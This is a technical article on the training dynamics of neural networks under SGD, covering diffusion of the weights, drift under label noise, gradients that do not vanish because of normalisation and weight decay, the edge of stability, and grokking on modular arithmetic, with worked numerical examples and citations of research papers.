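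"Slower" here means a smaller exponent, and a network with a larger learning rate can still end up further away. In the one-weight example at curvature 1, the squared displacement grows by a factor of 1.35 between steps 10 and 20 with a learning rate of 0.1 (an exponent of 0.43), and by 1.90 with a rate of 0.01 (an exponent of 0.93). Yet after 20 steps, the squared displacement is about 50 times larger at the higher rate.

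The model predicts the effect of batch size less well. In its formula for the squared distance, batch size only multiplies the whole result, so it should not affect the exponent c. The measured exponent did change with batch size, though not steadily in one direction. This may be partly because the runs differed in length. Two epochs contain about 80,000 steps with batches of 32 but 2,500 with batches of 1,024, and in a separate test Kunin and colleagues found that the fitted c rises with the length of the run.

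That rise is puzzling, because in a settled basin the distance must eventually level off. Kunin and colleagues suggest that the squared distance may be a sum of several power laws. Random movement combined with a small steady movement would produce such a sum. If the squared distance after k steps were 0.01k + 0.000001k², for example, the first term would be larger for the first 10,000 steps and the second would be larger after that, so the fitted exponent would climb from 1 towards 2. The steady movement could come from a loss that was still falling slowly.

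*Almost Bayesian* (2025) describes the reverse pattern over whole training runs, with super-diffusion early and sub-diffusion late. An exponent therefore needs to be reported with the part of training over which it was measured.

### Whether the weights move in closed loops

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, earlier claimed that the most likely paths of SGD in deep networks are closed loops. Their argument starts from the unevenness of gradient noise, which was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions in the networks they measured. They assumed that the weights have a unique stationary distribution and split the gradient into a part that accounts for this distribution and a remainder. They also assumed that the remainder has no sources or sinks, like the flow of an incompressible liquid,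 so it carries the weights around without changing their distribution.

Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels for 100,000 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001. They saved the weights after every epoch and discarded the first 1,000. In the changes between epochs, slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones, whereas pure noise would have made them equally strong. The weights also stayed correlated over very long gaps. The slow fluctuations did not form sharp peaks at particular frequencies, which they attributed to the nonlinearity of the forces.

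Kunin and colleagues agree that the path circulates but dispute that it forms closed loops. Two oscillations with periods of 2 and 3 steps return to their starting point together every 6 steps, whereas two with periods of 1 and √2 never do. Real data produce many curvatures with no simple ratios between them, so the path is more likely to fill a surface than to repeat itself.

The two papers also describe circulation in different spaces. Chaudhari and Soatto's loops are in the space of weights, while Kunin and colleagues plotted the network's position along each direction against its velocity. A noisy pendulum circulates on that kind of plot even though its position only swings back and forth.

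Circulation among the weights needs more than uneven noise. For two directions with curvatures a₁ and a₂ and no momentum, Kunin and colleagues' equations make it proportional to

D₁₂ (a₁ − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂),

where D₁₂ is the covariance between the noise in the two directions. If the noises are uncorrelated, there is no circulation, however unequal they are. By assuming that the noise is proportional to the Hessian, Kunin and colleagues set D₁₂ to zero, so their model rules out this kind of circulation from the start.

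Chaudhari and Soatto's measurements may also have a simpler explanation. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight in a direction with curvature 0.001 stays correlated with its past values for about a million steps even if it doesn't circulate. So neither experiment settles whether the weights of deep networks move in loops. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites both papers for circular currents but does not state that the loops close.

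### Assumptions that may fail

The particle model treats the noise in different batches as independent, but in practice each epoch usually uses every image exactly once. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that this makes the noise partly cancel. If the weights barely change during an epoch, the batch gradients average to the full gradient, so their noise adds up to zero.

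The effect is largest in flat directions. In the one-weight example with zero curvature, 1,000 batches per epoch and noise that does not depend on the weight, the squared displacement would rise to 2.5 halfway through the epoch and return to 0 at the end, instead of reaching 10. In real networks, the noise cancels less completely because it changes as the weights move.

Kühn and Rosenow predict that the weights spread equally only in directions above a certain curvature, and that below it the variance shrinks in proportion to the curvature. They analysed the 5,000 steepest directions of LeNet, a small image classifier, and found that accounting for this smaller variance lowered the estimated fluctuation of the loss by 62% compared with assuming equal spread. This does not conflict with Kunin and colleagues' test of equal spread, which covered two of the thirty steepest directions in a network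 with more than 11 million weights.

Other assumptions are also doubtful. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that the Hessian of a trained network can have negative eigenvalues, which a basin cannot have. Some researchers argue that gradient noise takes extreme values too often to fit the bell curve the model uses. If noise is proportional to curvature, there is no noise where curvature is 0, so the model excludes the endless wandering in the last column of the table.

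This kind of wandering occurs in at least one small network. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) studied a model of the sense of smell that kept learning from randomly chosen examples after training was complete. The randomness of the sampling alone made the model's internal features drift, without measurably changing its performance.

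The model also assumes that the size of the noise stays constant. Kunin and colleagues discuss a counterexample in which a linear model has to output zero for every input. The noise shrinks as the weight approaches the solution, and SGD stops. They call this a pathological edge case, but something similar happens whenever a network fits all its training data exactly under the squared loss, because the gradient is then zero for every example and therefore for every batch.

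### Noise that pushes in one direction

Noise can persist at zero loss if the training targets are noisy. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied SGD with label noise, which adds a fresh random amount to the target at every step. They proved that this noise, although it averages to zero, moves the weights toward particular settings among those that fit the original targets.

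The model with output w₁w₂x, from the first section, shows how. Let the input be 1 and the target be 1, so that (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) both fit perfectly. At each step, let r be the output minus the noisy target. SGD on half the squared error subtracts ηrw₂ from w₁ and ηrw₁ from w₂. Squaring the new weights and taking the difference gives

w₁² − w₂² ← (1 − η²r²)(w₁² − w₂²).

The weights don't move without noise, because r is zero. When the noise is +1 or −1, r² averages about 1, and the effects of positive and negative noise don't cancel because r appears squared. With a learning rate of 0.01, the gap between w₁² and w₂² halves about every 7,000 steps, and the weights drift from (2, 0.5) towards (1, 1). Halving the learning rate makes the drift take four times as many steps.

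In this model, the sum of the curvatures, a common measure of sharpness, is w₁² + w₂². The noise lowers it from 4.25 to 2, its minimum on the zero-loss set, by moving the weights to the flattest solution without changing the function.

Li, Wang and Arora explain the general mechanism in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). Noise keeps pushing the weights a short distance off the zero-loss set, of order √η for learning rate η, and the gradient pulls them back. On average, the pull also moves the weights slightly along the set, towards places where the loss rises less steeply away from the set. This movement is only of order η² per step, but no force opposes it, so it adds up over about 1/η² steps.

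Blanc and colleagues' proof covered only about the first η^−1.6 steps of this drift, where η is the learning rate. The weights move a distance of order η^0.4 in that time. If we ignore constants, a learning rate of 0.001 gives 63,000 steps and a distance of 0.06. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to the full 1/η² steps, which is a million in this example.

### Experiments with label noise

In larger models, the drift can also improve predictions on new inputs. Blanc and colleagues used SGD to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error soon reached zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements levelled out at a high value without label noise, but with it fell to zero over a much longer time that grew as 1/η². They also fitted a small network to a few points on a plane. The fitted curve had a length of about 5.2 without label noise,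 whereas with it the network first fitted the points and then slowly straightened the curve to a length of about 4.3.

In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved that label noise leads SGD close to a stationary point of the loss plus a sharpness penalty. The penalty's strength is ησ²/B, where σ² is now the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size. A momentum of 0.9 makes the penalty ten times stronger.

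They tested this on a ResNet-18 with two sets of starting weights, both of which classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but did poorly on new images. The first set came from gradient descent on the full dataset and had a test accuracy of 76%. The second came from training the network on random labels and then on the true ones, and had a test accuracy of 48%. They then continued training with 20% of the labels flipped at random, without weight decay or data augmentation. Starting from the first set, the network reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from random weights. Starting from the second, it came within one percentage point of that accuracy. Sharpness fell as test accuracy rose.

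This experiment does not completely isolate the drift, because flipping labels also changes which outputs minimise the cross-entropy. In the two-class version of Damian and colleagues' theory, the best margin at a flip probability of 0.2 is ln 4, about 1.4. A network with a loss near zero has much larger margins, so some of its early movement must be ordinary optimisation towards the smaller margin. The matrix experiment avoids this problem because its noise averages to zero, which leaves the minimum of the squared loss in the same place.

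### Whether noise always favours flat solutions

Later work extended the result in some settings. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proved that, for a class of two-layer networks, SGD with label noise and small enough steps reaches the flattest of all zero-loss solutions from any starting point. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) found that Adam drifts slowly in a similar way, but towards solutions that are flat by a different measure.

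Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD favours solutions where the gradient fluctuates least, which are not always the flattest. Their theory covers networks of linear layers, and a three-weight case shows the difference. An input x of 1 or −1 passes through a weight a, and then through weights b and c to two outputs, abx and acx. The targets are x and 0, so every perfect solution has b = 1/a and c = 0. If the noise in the two targets has variances s₁ and s₂, then

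sharpness = 2a² + 1/a²

average squared gradient = (s₁ + s₂)a² + s₁/a².

If the variances are equal, both quantities are smallest at the same value of a, where the sharpness is 2.83. If the variances are 0.01 and 0.99, the gradient fluctuates least at a² = 0.1, where the sharpness is 10.2. Shrinking a reduces the effect of the noisy second output, but b must then grow to keep the first output correct. SGD would therefore drift from the flattest solution to a much sharper one without any change in the noise-free loss.

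Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in nonlinear networks, including transformers, which became sharper as the label noise became more uneven. The drift stopped when they switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full dataset, so the batch noise must have been causing it.

With other kinds of noise, the drift may not reduce any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which the weights cycle forever under SGD with ordinary batches, but nobody has shown that this happens in large networks.

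Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to training on two copies of each example with slightly different targets, which no network can fit exactly. They suggest that other hard-to-fit data may have a similar effect. If so, the five ImageNet networks may have drifted towards particular solutions as well as moving at random. But the drift would probably have been too slow to account for much of the movement over 50,000 steps. Momentum of 0.9 makes the ResNets' learning rate of 0.0001 act like 0.001, which gives the drift a time scale of about a million steps. The same estimate for the VGG networks is 100 million steps. Both estimates leave out constants that depend on the network and the data, and averaging the noise over batches of 256 images would slow the drift further.

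## Networks whose loss settles while the gradient does not vanish

The gradient of the loss over the whole training set is needed to tell whether a network is moving around a stationary point or has never reached one, because the distance its weights travel does not distinguish the two cases.

Lipton's early experiment measured only the weights, which he recorded every ten epochs while training five copies of an 819,557-weight convolutional network on MNIST for 200 epochs. By epoch 100, none of the five made training errors, but their weights kept moving, which he interpreted as travel through a large flat basin. Copies that started from identical weights but saw the images in different orders also ended up far apart.

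The loss may still have been falling, so some of this movement may have been ordinary optimisation. Lipton also used weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and both can move the weights. He suggested that the weights might reach a stationary point on datasets a network cannot fit so closely, but later measurements showed nearly the opposite.

### The full gradient on ImageNet

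Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet101 on ImageNet and tracked the gradient of the average training loss, excluding the weight decay penalty. They estimated it from 160,000 images at a time. Sampling makes the estimate slightly too long on average. If the gradients of single images typically differ from the true gradient by about 4, the estimate would have a length of about 4/√160,000 = 0.01 even where the true gradient was zero. The measured lengths were far greater. The table gives their approximate ranges over 90 epochs at three constant learning rates.

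| Learning rate | Length of the full gradient | Scatter of single-image gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4–0.5 | 3.2–4 |
| 0.01 | 0.6–1.2 | 8–10 |
| 0.001 | 0.5–2 | 12–16 |

Under the usual schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs, the loss levelled out within each stage while the gradient stayed roughly the same length. To check whether 90 epochs were too few, Zhang and colleagues extended the run at a learning rate of 0.01 to 300 epochs. The loss did not clearly improve after about epoch 50, and the gradient did not shrink. They saw the same pattern in Transformer-XL, a language model they trained on Wikipedia text and measured on 900,000 tokens.

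On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient of a ResNet did fall to zero. With cross-entropy loss, this must happen when a network of bounded weights fits all its data, because an example's gradient shrinks to zero as the probability assigned to its wrong classes does. The gradient therefore seems to persist in networks that cannot fit all their data, which are the ones Lipton expected to stop. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports a similar split. With well-suited optimisers, the full gradient shrank on CIFAR-10 and in the language model BERT, but hardly shrank in GPT-2 and grew on ImageNet. The GPT-2 and ImageNet losses were still falling, so those runs are not evidence of what happens on a plateau.

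### What a settled loss implies about the gradient

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by a stationary distribution, under which only averages over time settle. As evidence, they compared two ways of computing the training loss on ImageNet. Averaging it over all the steps of an epoch gave a smooth curve, while using only the loss at the epoch's last step gave a jagged one.

They also proved that the expected change in loss per step, averaged over the first n steps, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. For plain networks, the proof relies mainly on weight decay, which confines the weights to a bounded region if they start small enough. Once the loss is bounded, the rest of the proof is nearly routine. For example, if a loss always lies between 0 and 10, its changes over n steps cannot average more than 10/n.

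This guarantee is weak because a loss that stayed at 1 for 10 steps, at 2 for the next 100, at 1 for the next 1,000 and so on would satisfy it, even though its running average would keep rising and falling forever. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may have no limit and that their theorem does not predict how low it gets.

Bounded weights do have a more useful consequence, which is that most of the measured gradient must cancel out over time. Adding up n steps of SGD with learning rate η and weight decay λ gives

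average gradient = (w₀ − wₙ)/(ηn) − λ · (average weights).

If the norm of the ResNet's weight vector stays below 200, with η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and n = 100,000, the first term has norm at most 0.04 and the second at most 0.02, so the average gradient has norm at most 0.06. The gradients measured at single moments had norms of 0.4 to 0.5. They must therefore change direction over time and largely cancel in the average, as they would if the weights were bouncing around in a steep valley.

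### Why there may be no stationary point to reach

Many networks have no stationary point that training could settle at, as Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, proved. The cause is a combination of weight decay and normalisation layers, which rescale the output of the layer before them to a standard size. Doubling the weights w of that earlier layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so for every positive number c,

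L(cw) = L(w).

The slope of the left-hand side with respect to c must be zero. At c = 1, that slope is w·∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to the weights. The penalty λ‖w‖²/2 adds a gradient of λw, which is parallel to the weights. The product of w with the gradient of the whole objective is then

w·(∇L + λw) = λ‖w‖².

This is positive unless w is zero. The gradient of the loss is perpendicular to the weights, so it cannot cancel weight decay, which pulls them toward zero. In the one-weight example in the first section, by contrast, the gradient of the loss directly opposed weight decay, and the two balanced at a weight of 0.909.

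*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) uses a two-weight loss that shows what happens instead:

L(x, y) = x²/(x² + y²).

At (1, 1), the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to the weight vector. Every point with x = 0 and y ≠ 0 is a perfect solution, but weight decay keeps shrinking y. The curvature along x at such a point is 2/y², so the valley gets steeper as y shrinks.

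Gradient descent cannot stay in a valley that curves too sharply. On the loss Sx²/2, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If the curvature S exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x flips sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With η = 0.1, the curvature limit is 20, which the example reaches when y falls to 0.32. Starting from y = 1 with λ = 0.0005, that takes about 23,000 steps. After that, any small displacement in x grows and the loss rises.

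Larger networks behave similarly. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* reports that the loss of a 32-layer ResNet, trained by full-batch gradient descent on a small dataset, swung between almost zero and high values. In the small network in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank the weights of the two normalised layers much faster than those of the output layer, which has no normalisation after it.

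In practice, normalisation layers add a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero, so stationary points can exist. Ahn and colleagues point out that these points lie only where the layer's input is about as small as ε. The curvature there is of order 1/ε, which is far too large for gradient descent to settle there at ordinary learning rates.

This argument does not by itself explain the ImageNet measurements. Zhang and colleagues left out the penalty, and the gradient of the loss alone can be zero in a normalised network, as it is wherever x = 0 in the example. The argument does rule out a point at which the weights stop changing.

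### A steady rate of turning

With SGD, the shrinkage from weight decay usually comes into balance with an opposite effect of the gradient steps. A sideways step always lengthens the weights, by Pythagoras's theorem. If g is the gradient on the current batch, the new squared length is

(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

The length stops changing on average when growth matches shrinkage, or η²‖g‖² ≈ 2ηλ‖w‖². The length of a step relative to the weights is then

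η‖g‖/‖w‖ ≈ √(2ηλ).

Because the step is perpendicular to the weights, this ratio is also the angle the weights turn through. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, they turn by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, at every step. Defazio tested the balance on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a constant learning rate and no momentum. The ratio of gradient length to weight length differed between layers at first, but all the normalised layers soon approached the predicted value and stayed there for the rest of the 100 epochs.

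Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived the angle for other optimisers. For SGD with momentum α, it is √(2ηλ/(1 + α)), or 0.007 radians in the example if α = 0.9. Each step is smaller than without momentum, but successive steps point in similar directions, so the weights turn further over many steps. For AdamW, the angle is

√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)),

where β₁ is its momentum setting. A learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9 give about 0.003 radians.

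A steady rate of turning is not evidence of learning. Kosson and colleagues derived their formulas for a random walk, in which the gradient is pure noise, and found that the formulas also predict the behaviour of real networks well. The angle per step, like the step length in the previous section, does not by itself determine how far the weights go. At 0.01 radians a step, weights that always turned in the same direction would turn through a right angle in 157 steps. If they turned randomly in a space of many dimensions, they would be about 53 degrees from their starting direction after 10,000 steps and nearly perpendicular to it after 100,000.

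The balance also helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found longer gradients at smaller learning rates, which surprised them. Halving the weights of a normalised layer doubles its gradient without changing the network's outputs. At balance, the length of the weights is proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate shortens the weights and lengthens the gradients by a factor of 1.8. In the table above, the scatter of single-image gradients rose about 2.5-fold with the first tenfold cut and 1.6-fold with the second. Gradient length is therefore a poor measure of how close a normalised network is to convergence, unless it is multiplied by the length of the weights.

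Cutting the learning rate η a hundredfold reduces the turning angle at balance only tenfold, because the angle is proportional to √η. Defazio's remedy is to lower the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which makes the angle proportional to η. Apte applies the same rule to another optimiser, Muon, and proves that it lets training approach a stationary point of the original loss. Under this rule, decay shrinks the weights by an amount of order η² per step, which becomes negligible beside the gradient step as η falls.

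### Oscillation at the edge of stability

The gradient can fail to vanish even without batch noise or weight decay. In full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hover there, a regime called the edge of stability. Sharpness here means the largest curvature in any direction, not the sum of the curvatures used in the previous section. Ahn and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, gradient descent from almost any starting point cannot converge to a stationary point sharper than 2/η.

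Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, tracked a vision transformer trained with the squared loss on part of CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and the loss rose. But the sharpness soon dropped below 200, the oscillation shrank, and the cycle started again. By about step 3,600 the weights were oscillating in two directions at once.

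A small example shows why the sharpness drops. Take the loss

L(x, y) = yx²/2 − 0.0001y.

The curvature along x is y. While x is close to zero, the loss falls slowly as y rises, so gradient descent increases y. Once y passes 200, x flips sign and grows in magnitude at each step. The slope along y is x²/2 − 0.0001, so a large enough x reverses it and pushes y back down, after which x shrinks. The sign of x doesn't affect y because x is squared.

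Over many cycles, x² must average 0.0002 to keep y near 200. A typical x is then about 0.014, which makes the slope along x about 2.8. This is 28,000 times the slope of 0.0001 that drives y upward, but it produces no lasting movement along x. The bouncing also adds an average of 0.02 to the loss. If the loss included a separate term in a third weight, gradient descent would keep lowering that term while x bounced.

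Cohen and colleagues generalised this reasoning into an equation for the averaged path, which they call the central flow. With a single bouncing direction, it is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + (σ²/2)∇S),

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η, so the equation has no free quantity to fit. They proved that the loss along the central flow never rises, even though the loss at the actual weights goes up and down. The bounces raise the average loss by σ²/η above the loss on the central flow. In the vision transformer, the squared gradient was also much smaller along the central flow than at the weights themselves, since most of the gradient went into bouncing across the valley.

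The central flow stayed close to gradient descent in several kinds of network, but its derivation is informal, and it was less accurate at large learning rates, after large spikes in the loss, and often with cross-entropy. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends it to momentum, Adam and AdamW. Building on work by Berthier, the paper separates three time scales. The weights jump from one side to the other at almost every step, the size of these jumps rises and falls over a longer period, and their centre drifts more slowly still. Averaging the loss over a few steps removes the first motion but not the second, which can look like instability in a network that is making steady progress.

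These results are for full-batch training, so they cannot fully account for the ImageNet runs, where batch noise also scatters the weights. They do show that the weights' underlying movement can be slow and orderly even when the gradient is large at every step. The path the weights take may be hard to predict. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, trained an 83-parameter network to classify irises and found hints of both regular and chaotic behaviour, depending on the learning rate.

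### Convergence of averages

In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, Chandramoorthy and colleagues propose a definition of convergence that can apply even if the weights never settle, because it is based on what the network computes. For each example, they average the loss over all the training steps so far. Training converges under this definition if the average approaches a limit for every example and the limit is the same from almost any starting weights.

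They treat this as an assumption and offer an experiment to support it. They trained four copies of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The second-layer weights of the four copies moved through different regions, while the running averages of their test accuracy converged. Converging accuracy is weaker than the assumption, since networks can have equal accuracy and make different mistakes. The separation of the weights is also weaker evidence than it appears, because reordering a layer's units changes its weights without changing the function the network computes.

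Using this definition, Chandramoorthy and colleagues study generalisation without a final set of weights. They define a coefficient β as the largest change in any example's average loss when one training example is replaced by another, and they prove that a small β limits the gap between training and test loss. In experiments with averages over 1,200 epochs, they mislabelled up to half of the training images. Their estimate of β and the test error both rose with the share of wrong labels. The estimate is only a lower bound, so it cannot show that a network's β is small.

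The average loss can settle while individual predictions remain unreliable. A loss on one photograph that alternates between 0.1 and 2.3 has the same average as a loss that stays at 1.2. The alternating network might classify the photograph correctly at every other step, so whether a user gets the right answer could depend on the step at which the weights were saved. The average also doesn't reflect how the network divides probability among the wrong classes, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. A network could switch from mistaking a cat for a dog to mistaking it for a fox without any change in the loss.

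Changes inside the network can fall outside the definition. The loss on every example would stay the same if two units swapped roles, or if the features and the readout rotated together as in the earlier three-class example.

Late changes are also easy to overlook in a running average, because it gives every epoch equal weight. Suppose test accuracy is constant for 1,100 epochs and then jumps by five percentage points. After another 100 epochs, the running average has risen by only 0.4 points. An average over a recent window would show the jump much sooner, but no finite window can rule out a change that has not started yet.

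## Grokking: slow change under weight decay after the data are fitted

Grokking is a late change in a network's answers on new inputs, which sometimes go from guesswork to near-perfect accuracy. Researchers usually study it with modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1, a sum that reaches p wraps round to 0, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network trains on some of the p² entries in the full table of sums and has to fill in the rest. Memorising the training entries doesn't help with the others, but a network that has learned to add this way gets them all right.

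Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on tables for addition, division and several other operations, most of them modulo 97. The network had two layers and about 400,000 weights. It received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it had no information about the numbers' size or order. In their best-known run, it trained on half of the division table. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely rose before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to approach 100%. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then began to fall.

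The rise looks sudden because researchers usually plot grokking on a logarithmic time axis. By these figures, it took about 900,000 steps, several times longer than the delay before it.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained on between 25% and 30% of the entries in a table of ways to reorder five objects. Removing one percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so removing five would lengthen it about five- to eightfold. Fitting the training entries consistently took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose almost together. The network never generalised on the operation x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95% of its table.

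Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed to generalize, compared with most of the other changes tested. But the million-step run used no weight decay, so weight decay can't fully explain grokking.

### A general solution that forms before accuracy rises

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of the possible sums, about 3,800, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. It soon fitted these sums, but its held-out accuracy approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

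The trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. For inputs a and b, the network gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term is largest when c is the right answer. A single term with k = 1 would separate neighbouring answers poorly, since the right one would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network instead uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

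When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition (2026)* treats this circular arrangement as an established result for networks trained on modular arithmetic.

Nanda and colleagues then measured two new losses throughout training, one with only the five key frequencies left in and one with only those five taken out. Both changed smoothly before held-out accuracy rose, as expected if the general solution was growing. The researchers divide training into memorisation, formation of the general solution, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorised answers and held-out accuracy rises sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the delay as interference, with noise from the memorised solution drowning out a general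 solution that already exists.

These measures use five key frequencies identified from the finished network, so someone watching the run for the first time would not know which frequencies to follow. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) reports that, in its small transformers, grokking changes how an existing circuit encodes its inputs rather than switching to a different part of the network.

### Movement along the zero-loss set

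In the first section, weight decay moved a two-weight model along its zero-loss line. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) trained the same kind of model on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights started at (−1, 1) and reached roughly (0, 2) within about ten steps. Over the next few hundred steps they moved to about (1, 1), where the model could add any two numbers.

The same thing happens in larger models. With weight decay of strength λ, gradient flow on the loss L follows

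dθ/dt = −∇L − λθ.

Musat proved that, close to the zero-loss set, the gradient ∇L is almost at right angles to the set. It can therefore cancel the part of the weight decay that would pull the weights off the set, but not the part that points along it. What remains is

dθ/dt = −λP(θ)θ,

where P(θ) keeps only the directions that leave every training output unchanged to first order. This is gradient descent on the length of the weights, restricted to the zero-loss set. At (0, 2) in the example, P(θ)θ is (−1, 1), so the weights move in the direction (1, −1), towards (1, 1).

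The movement stops when the weight vector is at right angles to the zero-loss set. In the linear example, this happens only at the shortest solution. In a deep network, the set is curved and may have several such points, so the network may not reach the shortest solution.

The equation is exact only as λ approaches zero. With λ = 0.01, the two-weight model ends with an output of 1.99 on its training example, and with λ = 0.2 it ends with 1.82. A smaller penalty keeps the weights closer to the zero-loss set but makes them move along it more slowly. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir proved a similar result, in which the weights first move quickly to a set of stationary points of the loss and then drift along it while their length falls.

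Neither result proves that grokking occurs, because the first solution might already generalise, or the shorter one might not. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that it does occur in linear models with more features than training examples. In the simplest case, the target is zero for every input. Training quickly brings the outputs on the training examples close to zero, but fitting them does not change the random initial weights in directions that none of the examples reach. The weights in those directions cause errors on new inputs until weight decay removes them. Xu, Vardi and Safran proved that a small enough λ can make this delay arbitrarily long, and extended the result to any target the linear model can represent.

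Musat also simulated a case in which the training loss stayed at zero. The network had two layers and added modulo 37, with 70% of the 703 distinct pairs as training data. He updated the first layer using his approximate equation, and at every step he computed a second layer that fitted the training data perfectly. Held-out accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps but was perfect after about 2,000. During that time, the first layer's representations of the numbers formed circles. This is strong evidence that features can reorganise usefully without a falling training loss. The result comes from simulating an approximation, although in small networks that Musat trained normally, the training steps were also closest to the predicted direction while held-out performance was improving.

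Musat's theory assumes the squared loss, so it does not strictly cover networks trained on cross-entropy.

### How long the slide takes

Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η advances the time in these equations by η. In a linear model, weight decay therefore multiplies the part of the weights along the zero-loss set by 1 − ηλ at each step, so this part shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this takes 20,000 steps, and a hundredfold reduction takes about 92,000.

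AdamW is slower. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, measured the squared length V of the weights in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Plain gradient descent should shrink V at a rate of 2ηλ per step, but in one-layer transformers V typically shrank at 0.24 times that rate. They predict the delay between fitting and generalising as

ln(V_fit/V*) / (2κηλ),

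where V_fit is the squared length when the network first fits its data, V* is the value at which held-out accuracy rises, and κ is the correction of 0.24. For example, if V has to fall tenfold and ηλ is 0.001, the delay is about 4,800 steps instead of 1,150.

After calibrating κ and V* on one combination of settings, Truong and colleagues predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%. The delays varied 41-fold, so this is a demanding test of how the delay depends on the settings. The formula does not explain the value of V*. κ also ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 across network designs.

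They also removed weight decay in some runs, and held the length of the weights fixed in others, from the moment the network first fitted its data. None of these six runs grokked, whereas all three unaltered runs did. The weights in the altered runs turned only about 12 degrees from their direction at fitting, while about 47 degrees seemed necessary for grokking. Shrinking the weights is not enough by itself, because rescaling all the weights of a homogeneous network leaves its predicted classes unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that weight decay caused the rise in accuracy in these networks, although it can't rule out that the altered runs would have grokked much later.

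### Which part of the movement changes predictions

Some movement along the zero-loss set has no effect on any prediction. Suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, its only training example is (1, 1, 0) with target 2, and x₃ is zero in every input it will receive. If the weights start at (0, 2, 10), weight decay takes them close to (1, 1, 0). Their squared length falls by about 102, from 104 to about 2, but 100 of that drop comes from w₃, which never affects an output.

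*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) separates the two kinds of movement. The "grokking subspace" contains the directions that leave all training predictions unchanged but alter predictions on other inputs. In the example, this is the direction (1, −1, 0). For linear models with the squared loss, Kim proved that movement in this subspace accounts for the slow part of the late fall in held-out error. The total length of the weights can therefore be a misleading measure of how much a network still has to learn.

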